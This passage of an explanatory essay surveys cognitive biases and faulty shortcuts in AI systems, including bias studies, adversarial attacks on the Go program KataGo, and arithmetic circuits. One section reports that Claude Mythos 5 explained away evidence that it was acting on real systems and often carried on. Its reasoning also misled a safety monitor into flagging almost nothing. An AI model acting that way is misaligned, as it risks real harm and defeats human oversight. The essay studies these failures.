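Prompts with more context and instructions usually reduced bias. In the availability scenarios, biased answers fell from 28% to 13%. The exception was overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character when their circumstances may be responsible. Biased answers in those scenarios rose from 33% to as much as 48%, perhaps because the extra detail drew attention to the person.

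### Does more reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. If biases come from answering too quickly, longer reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The 30 test items covered six biases. Each item described a management decision in two versions, one neutral and one with an added feature that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered each version ten times at each reasoning setting, using a scale of numbered options, for 12,350 calls in total.

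Kraishan's bias score for an item is

*s* = *k* × (average answer with the feature − average neutral answer) ÷ (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of options on the scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the usual human direction positive. Suppose a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 5.0 in the neutral version and 6.6 after a high number. The score is 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16. A score of zero means that the feature made no difference, and a negative score means that it moved the model the opposite way from people.

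| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |

Only anchoring went in the human direction. Framing also had a reliable effect, but in the opposite direction. All seven models leaned against the human direction on confirmation bias, escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in) and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains). But those averages didn't pass Kraishan's stricter test, which accounts for there being only five items per bias.

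Reasoning did not reliably change the size of the biases, measured regardless of direction. Reasoning models' bias scores were 0.03 higher on average than those of comparable models answering directly, but the uncertainty range includes zero. Bias also did not reliably fall as models wrote more. Asking a model to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring items, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the anchoring effect.

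The models' reasoning covered only a narrow range of lengths, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens (words or parts of words) with a limit of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 1,000 and 1,700 whatever limit Kraishan requested. The results don't show what happens when a model reasons for much longer, and none of these models is close to the most capable ones of late 2026.

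The negative scores are also hard to interpret. Kraishan treats any shift between versions as sensitivity to something irrelevant, but suggests that models may show reversed loss aversion because they choose the option with the higher expected value. If so, the difference between versions was relevant to someone maximising expected value, and the score doesn't measure an error. Some items also reverse the answer scale in the second version. The score corrects for this, so a model that picked option 9 out of 11 both times, whatever the options said, would appear to have shifted by 0.6.

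Knipper and colleagues got a more favourable result for reasoning. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave fewer biased answers than the same-sized Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, with the biggest difference on framing. The studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Knipper and colleagues counted only errors in the same direction as humans' errors. A model that moved from 0.2 to −0.3 on Kraishan's scale would appear unbiased in their test, even though framing now affects its answers more.

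Reasoning helps with some other biases. It nearly removed belief bias from Qwen3-14B's answers to logic problems, and it helped the models in Avena and colleagues' study with counterintuitive probability problems. Working through the steps in those tasks can expose the mistake. A single anchoring question contains nothing that would reveal the bias, either to a model or to the students whose SAT scores hardly predicted anchoring, so more thinking may continue from the same number.

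The type of reasoning also affects the size of a model's errors. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a short arithmetic breakdown brought errors on Bayes' rule problems close to the minimum. Asking for several estimates with a weight for each increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for several estimates without weights.

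Deliberation can even reduce accuracy. People often get worse at telling whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern when they try to explain their judgments. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested language models on six kinds of task where deliberation can hurt people, and found that written reasoning substantially lowered accuracy on three. The largest drop was 36 percentage points, between GPT-4o answering directly and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because these are different models. But written reasoning favours rules that are easy to state, so it can miss patterns that are easier to recognise than to describe.

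### When is following a number a mistake?

Evidence on whether anchoring shrinks as models become more capable is mixed. Jhang cites a 2025 study of 11 models by Huang and colleagues, who found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. Jhang also cites Lou and Sun, who found in 2026 that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the models reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

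This is hard to judge partly because a number in a prompt may be useful information. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports tests in which models looked for errors and counted them. When the prompt suggested a count that was too high, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models repeated it exactly in 93 to 100% of their answers, while two Gemini models never did. But the Gemini models weren't more accurate in general, since they missed two or three errors on average regardless of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported about three errors too many when the prompt gave no number, and almost exactly the right number when the prompt supplied it.

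Whether trusting the number is a good policy therefore depends on how often prompts are right. Jhang's anchoring test distinguishes reasonable trust from bias by presenting the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A sensible model should ignore the random number and give weight to the reliable one. A model that shifts its answer equally far in both cases is biased, and one that never shifts is discarding useful information.

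### Newer models that search for evidence

Most bias tests ask one question and take one answer, but many models now work as agents that search for information before answering. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten such agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They invented 1,000 small fictional worlds so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In the anchoring test, the first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one supporting neither. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the first two. The agent could make three calls before answering, each to run a search or open a document.

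In a separate test of confirmation bias, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table shows the effects in both tests, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Extra wrong answers when the misleading document came first | Anchoring trials with no definite answer | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | −2.0 |
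| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 42.0 |

The stronger Claude models resisted the user's wrong suggestion, while GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than Luna, the faster and weaker model in its family. The strongest model in each family showed the largest anchoring effect, but the weaker models often declined to choose, which Xiao and Yu counted as not giving the wrong answer. Dividing each effect by the share of trials that produced an answer roughly corrects for this. The corrected effects are 59 points for Haiku 4.5 and 27 for Opus 5, and 56 for Luna and 49 for Sol. By this measure, anchoring affected the stronger models less when they gave an answer.

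The two strongest models in the table also failed in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials, while Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, opened it in 175 of 199. Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer when it opened that document, but did so in 43% of the trials when it didn't. This resembles Simon's satisficing, since the agent often settled for what it had already found. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those, so reading more wouldn't have helped it much.

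When all the evidence was in the prompt, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The same model can therefore look unbiased in a questionnaire and biased when it has to decide what to read. Agents also stuck with unproductive searches. After ten failed steps, Opus 5 was 15 percentage points less likely to change its approach than after a neutral history of the same length, and Haiku 4.5 was about 7 points less likely.

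### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Highly capable models also differ greatly in how often they guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

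Suppose one model can correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another can correctly answer only 60 and guesses on 4% of the rest. If every guess is wrong, the first gives about 18 wrong answers and the second about two, so the less capable model makes fewer false statements.

A model can guess often without being overconfident. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing is the best policy even when the model gives its answer a low chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model's guessing rate may therefore depend on what its developers rewarded. To test for overconfidence, researchers would need to collect the model's stated confidence in each answer and compare it with how often the answers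 are right.

### Which biases fall, stay or reverse?

As language models become more capable, the errors that decline most are those they can catch by calculating or checking their steps. Within a few years, models stopped giving the tempting wrong answers to Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles, and larger models tended to answer Bini and colleagues' belief-based questions more rationally. The conjunction error has also become less common. Imannezhad and colleagues, cited by Jhang, found it in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's. These improvements are less reliable when a problem resembles a famous one but has a different answer.

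Anchoring, in which a number pulls the answer towards it, has lasted longest among the classic biases, though perhaps in a weaker form in larger models. The pull can't be detected from a single question, and following such numbers is often useful. Misleading suggestions remain a problem for similar reasons. When Avena and colleagues added flawed arguments for wrong answers, taken from other models' mistakes, performance fell by 34% on average, and written reasoning gave no clear protection. But Xiao and Yu's results for Claude show that at least some newer models can resist a user's wrong suggestion when they can look for evidence.

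Framing is the only bias with reliable evidence of a reversal, and that evidence comes from five items. The trend in preference-based questions is also unclear. Bini and colleagues found that choices became more human-like up to 2024, while the newer models Kraishan tested mostly leaned the other way. The two studies used different questions, so the models may not have changed direction. Testing late-2026 models on Bini and colleagues' 16 questions would help settle this.

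## Do systems that outperform people still rely on shortcuts that fail?

In 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. KataGo is newer and stronger than AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, so a lack of capability doesn't explain its loss. It might explain the biases of language models, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

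### KataGo and the ring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches through positions that could follow.

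In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It first won by luring KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points, which let the attacker end the game. After the researchers added a rule against that, the attacker learned to build a small group, let KataGo surround it, and then surround KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo didn't rescue the ring, and lost the game when the ring was captured.

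| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The extra computation helps, but KataGo still lost most games with about 2,400 times as much.

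The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone.

During these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. To find what it misjudged, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and left a gap in the other. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the activity in the same places, which suggests that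 the closed ring itself causes the misjudgment.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on larger groups, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Suppose the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing a running total from each stone to the next. The total is right for a line of stones, but on a ring it can go round again and count the same points twice. A group with three empty points would then appear to have six, and seem much safer than it is.

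Self-play does little to correct such a rule. Suppose large rings decide one ordinary game in 1,000, and KataGo loses all of those. Fixing the fault would raise its win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, and an opponent with the same fault won't try to exploit it. But an opponent who knows about the fault can build a ring in nearly every game. Omohundro's bird kept attacking its reflection for a similar reason.

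### How well did the defences hold?

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer had it start 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by using rings. According to *Beyond the Board*, another attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at the same setting, and 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The developer then added examples of that attack to the training, and Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker.

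They tried two other defences. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The table shows how the defended programs did against attackers trained to beat them, with 65,536 positions searched per move.

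| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so the convolutional design does not seem to be the whole problem. The transformer even lost 2.5% of games, at a lower search setting, to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play. Their suspicion is compatible with the developer's idea that the network uses a local rule, because a transformer could also learn such a rule if the rule worked in nearly all its games.

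Over the nine rounds of training, the defender usually learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, but the next attacker then won with a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it. People find all these variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's developer, who posts online as polytope, points out that there are far too many possible kinds of ring fight for a program to realistically learn them one at a time.

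The training did make attacks harder. A new attacker that used less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions, even though its network receives information about which moves that rule forbids.

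Some trained networks arrive at shortcuts that people also use, but neither of these weaknesses resembles a known human bias. Neither a list of human biases nor KataGo's wins against strong opponents would have led anyone to test it on rings.

### How language models add

Arithmetic makes it easier to see what a shortcut consists of, because researchers can compare the right procedure with what happens inside a network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model Llama 3 8B answers problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. They replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed.

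About 200 neurons in each of the network's later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of its accuracy. A neuron is a number inside the network that changes with the input. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to one of the numbers in the problem, for example by becoming active when the first number is even.

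The answer is the number with the highest total score. In a simplified version, suppose four rules each add a point:

- One favours answers from 150 to 180.
- One favours answers from 140 to 165.
- One favours even answers.
- One favours answers ending in 8.

The number 158 gets four points. No other number gets more than three, since 148 fails the first rule, 168 fails the second and 160 fails the last. The right answer gets the highest total even though no single rule can do the subtraction.

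To check whether the model depends on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, which kept accuracy from collapsing. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its mistakes. But together those rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer. For example, a neuron that responds to most even numbers may fail to respond to a particular one.

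Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If "about 92" means 88 to 97, the only number that fits both results is 95.

This works because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with each last digit, so the estimate only has to be roughly right. If the first path had produced a range from 98 to 107, the answer would have been 105, which has the right last digit but is ten too high. A person using the school method can make the same mistake by carrying an extra one, so you couldn't tell from the wrong answer alone which method produced it. Asking Claude doesn't help either, because it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

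The AI research company Goodfire describes a related method in *A Geometric Calculator*. To add 6 and 8, a model adds their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in parallel. Dividing by 5, for example, leaves remainders of 1 and 3, which add up to 4, the remainder for 14. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all have the same three remainders, so the model also needs some information about size, as Claude does.

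The models may use such methods partly because of how they process numbers. Llama 3 8B processes each whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit, while the school method requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a small network, trained for arithmetic, that learned a more complete procedure and adds five-digit numbers accurately.

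Even in addition, an ordinary test could miss a fault. In 55,555 + 44,445, the last digits add up to 10, and the carried one then passes through four columns that each add up to 9. A column of random digits adds up to 9 one time in ten, so four in a row happen about once in 10,000 sums. A network that got only these long carries wrong would score above 99.99% on random sums but fail whenever someone chose numbers that produced a long carry.

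### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

Some of Anthropic's most capable models made an error that looks much more like human thinking than KataGo's rings or Llama's number rules do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published in September 2026, describes tests in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake let them reach the real internet.

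Claude Mythos 5 met many signs that it was dealing with real systems and explained nearly all of them away. After finding several real internet addresses, it wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated evidence as real in only 1% of steps, described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%.

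A second, unreleased model spent much longer testing whether the internet was real, and also reached the wrong conclusion. It read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time read 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

This resembles human confirmation bias, but the comparison between a model and its copies exaggerates the error, because the model had been told that it was in a simulation. Suppose it was 99% sure of this, and each clue was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one clue, the odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:2, so the model should still be about 98% sure, and it can reasonably dismiss any single clue. But ten independent clues multiply the odds against a simulation by 1,024, so the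 model is about 91% likely to be on the real internet. A model that compared each clue with its instructions separately, without combining the clues, could dismiss all ten and end up badly wrong.

Training may also have made "simulation" the default answer. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests this may bias its models towards that answer when they are uncertain. If so, the error is closer to that of the networks that behaved like rats, which applied a habit from earlier training where it no longer worked. Anthropic didn't find a definite cause.

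It is also unclear whether the model believed what it wrote. In one set of replays, Anthropic added evidence that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic paused the run to ask whether its actions could do real harm, the model acknowledged that they might in 13% of answers, or 27% when told that the answer was private. Confirmation bias in people is usually understood as a fault in how they form beliefs, whereas Mythos 5's statements may partly have been justifications for continuing. Anthropic tried comparing the statements with the model's internal activity, but found only weak evidence either way.

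Targeted training, rather than greater capability, seems to have reduced the error. Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning in simulated tests on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Anthropic then gave a half-trained version of the same model more exercises that reward appropriate behaviour, such as accepting that a legitimate obstacle has made a task impossible. That version averaged about 2.8. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2, and Anthropic thinks training of this kind may explain some of the improvement.

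### What checking can catch

In the same year, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. They could have done this while still using faulty shortcuts, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can go through a proof step by step and reject it if any step fails. A system can therefore make many bad attempts and still succeed if one is good.

Suppose a system finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

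1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A system that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will almost certainly solve it if it can make enough independent attempts and a reliable checker tests each one. Without a checker, a person who takes its first answer will be wrong 99 times in 100. Attempts that share a faulty shortcut aren't independent, so repetition may never produce a valid proof, though the checker will still reject the invalid ones.

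Go also has a perfect check, since the rules determine who has won, but this didn't protect KataGo because the check was applied to its training games, which were rarely decided by large rings. Mathematicians check the proof they rely on, whereas a Go player who trusts KataGo's evaluation of an unusual position is relying on its success in other positions.

Mythos 5 could have tested whether its surroundings were real, but it never did systematically. A second AI system might also have missed the mistake. Anthropic gave the record of the run to a monitor based on another Claude model, which flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

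## Can an AI's choices be predicted from the shortcuts it uses?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to choose suppliers and wants to predict what it will do in an untested case. An economist would ask what the agent wants and assume that it picks the best offer, regardless of the order of the quotes. A psychologist might expect a human error, such as a pull towards the first price the agent reads. An engineer who has studied this agent might know of a habit that neither of them would guess, such as rejecting any quote without a postcode. Researchers have tried all three approaches on language models.

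### Money pumps

The case for treating a capable AI as a maximiser of expected utility often begins with a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any contract for one it prefers. It starts with C, pays $1 to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now holds its original contract but has lost $3, and a rival can repeat the cycle until the agent's money runs out. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove this kind of waste.

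If an agent has no such cycles and can compare every pair of options, a number can represent how much it values each option. An observer who knows these numbers can predict every choice it makes between those options. Predicting choices between gambles requires further conditions, including the one people break in the certainty effect.

The online essay *there are no coherence theorems* rejects the argument's first premise, that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes do worse by its own preferences than it could have done. An agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid such losses. Suppose it has no preference between a supplier in Lyon and one in Turin, and a $100 discount from Lyon doesn't create one. No set of numerical values fits these preferences, because if Lyon and Turin had equal values, the discount would put Lyon ahead. The agent could lose $100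 by swapping discounted Lyon for Turin, then Turin for Lyon at full price. It can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, so it would stay with Turin after the first swap.

Such an agent is harder to predict, because its choice depends on which options it turned down earlier. It is less clear whether anyone would build one. In the discussion of the essay, a critic asked for a sensible example of a powerful and useful system with gaps in its preferences, and the only reply was that an example was on the way.

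A cycle in an AI's preferences also does no harm if nobody offers the trades that would exploit it, so training may leave it in place. Omohundro gives a similar example from evolution, which left a bird with a weakness for car bumpers.

### How consistent are language models' preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 language models over 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models saw two events at a time and answered only "A" or "B". Random choices among three events would form a cycle (the first preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, or the reverse) a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models' choices formed cycles less than 1% of the time.

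The researchers then gave each event an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*², chosen to fit the answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) ÷ √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. These values predicted new choices better for larger models. They also helped with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time, which still leaves many answers that the values don't predict.

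One criticism concerns the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picks option A, regardless of its content, each event gets 50% in the combined result, which the method counts as indifference. That may be a fair description of a model that has no preference but has to answer. But a user asks the question in only one order, and then the position of the options predicts such a model's answer better than any fitted value.

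Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When the choice was between questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Leaving out the models that strongly favoured options in one position weakened this to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, the same step left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is inconsistent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for measuring consistency, but the cause matters for prediction, because anyone who knows that a model favours the first option can often predict its choice without knowing its preferences.

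We also can't work out what a model prefers from the theory of rational choice, even if we know the model is consistent. In the same study, almost every model preferred abstract questions to questions that real people had asked. The abstract questions were the kind that lead to what models write when they are free to write anything. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

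Consistency can depend on the type of question too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concludes that assigning each item one fixed dollar value can't reproduce a model's average numerical judgments of priced offers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that how coherent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

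### Do the preferences affect anything else?

A person who cares about an outcome will usually work harder to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the same is true of seven language models. The researchers first fitted values to each model's choices, and these values correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Other language models judged pairs of the resulting texts without being told which prompt had produced each one.

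| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, rather than one ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, rather than "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, rather than none | 40.5% |

Offering the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Appealing to them to do well did improve it, so they had room to improve and the judges could notice when they did. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but their work got worse when the prize would fund something harmful. The fitted values therefore predicted which of two outcomes a model would pick, but were almost no help in predicting how well it would work for one.

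Experiments with games had a similar result. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard tests of how much they care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. The answers didn't consistently predict how the same models played three games in which those aims conflict. But a description fitted to a model's play in one game predicted its play in the others with some success. For our supplier agent, a few trial purchases would probably be more useful than a questionnaire about its values.

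### Human biases as a guide

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used known human biases to decide where to look for errors in language models. For each bias, they hypothesized a similar failure in a model, altered prompts in a way that should trigger it, and checked whether accuracy fell and whether the wrong answers had the expected form.

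Most of their tests used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. To test for framing effects, they put an irrelevant function before each of 164 programming exercises. The function contained a useless line, such as an instruction to return "False". Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and it copied the line into 81% of its answers. To test for anchoring, they supplied a function that began correctly but then included a faulty loop. When the prompt included at least one correct line, Codex reused the loop in 32 to 61% of its solutions, often mixed with correct code. The same approach uncovered prompts that led Codex to delete files it should have kept.

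The human biases were more useful here as a source of ideas than as predictions, since few programmers would copy a useless line from an unrelated function. Codex may have done so because it was trained to continue text, and code often repeats what came just before.

Codex is an old model that failed two thirds of these short exercises even without interference, and researchers now test models on faults in real software projects. Newer models match human psychology only in part. In Kraishan's tests, an irrelevant number still shifted their answers in the same direction as people's, but framing shifted them in the opposite direction. Such mismatches fit Griffiths's argument about human limits. A list of human biases can suggest tests for an AI, but it doesn't predict which way the results will go, and it omits faults like KataGo's.

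People can also mispredict an AI by expecting its abilities to go together as a person's do. Someone who can answer a hard physics question can almost certainly do simple arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model did on one question and judging how it would do on another, across 79 kinds of task. People's judgments followed regular patterns that the models' successes often didn't fit. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

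This is possible because people trust a better model more. In an invented example, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 20. People trust a weak model with only 10 easy questions, and it gets them all right, for 10 points. They trust a strong model with 80 questions, and it gets 72 right and 8 wrong, for a score of 72 − 160 = −88. The strong model is more capable, but people can't tell which questions it will get wrong. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may fail fewer of the questions that people expect them to get right.

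### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A researcher who can't predict an AI's choices from economics or psychology can instead study the AI's own habits by watching where it fails. This works only if the AI fails in the same way each time.

A consistent error is easier to predict than a random one, and therefore easier for an opponent to exploit. Suppose the right answer is 100. One model always answers 110, and another answers 90 or 110 at random with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all statistical bias, so an observer can predict its next answer exactly and correct it by subtracting 10. The second model's error is all variance, so nobody can predict its next answer. Averaging 25 independent answers from the second model reduces its expected squared error to 4, but averaging doesn't reduce the first model's error.

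Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this split in several language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They kept each model fixed, rather than retraining it on different samples, and generally gave it the same task at least 30 times. They call variance's share of the total error "incoherence".

The longer the models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors were, whether they were answering science questions, repairing real software, or answering questions about AI safety. Even among answers to the same question, longer ones were clearly more incoherent, with little difference in accuracy. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could still explain part of the overall pattern. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long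 reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors on both. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when a model's behaviour becomes less random. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 10 and 20, incoherence rises from 40% to 67% even though the variance halves, because the squared bias falls faster.

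Some of what the study counts as variance may also be predictable. On the multiple-choice tests, each repetition used a different random set of solved examples in the prompt. If certain examples push a model towards certain answers, an observer who knew about this effect could predict some of the variation between repetitions.

Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with a clear right answer, where training presumably rewarded that answer. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Averaging repeated attempts also has limited use outside a test, because an agent can't redo some actions, such as signing a contract.

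### Is it a goal or a mistake?

Even a perfectly consistent record of behaviour doesn't reveal what an agent is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this with people in mind, but the argument applies to any agent. Suppose the supplier agent always accepts the cheapest quote. Here are two explanations:

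- It wants to spend as little as possible, and always picks the best way to do that.
- It wants to spend as much as possible, and always picks the worst way to do that.

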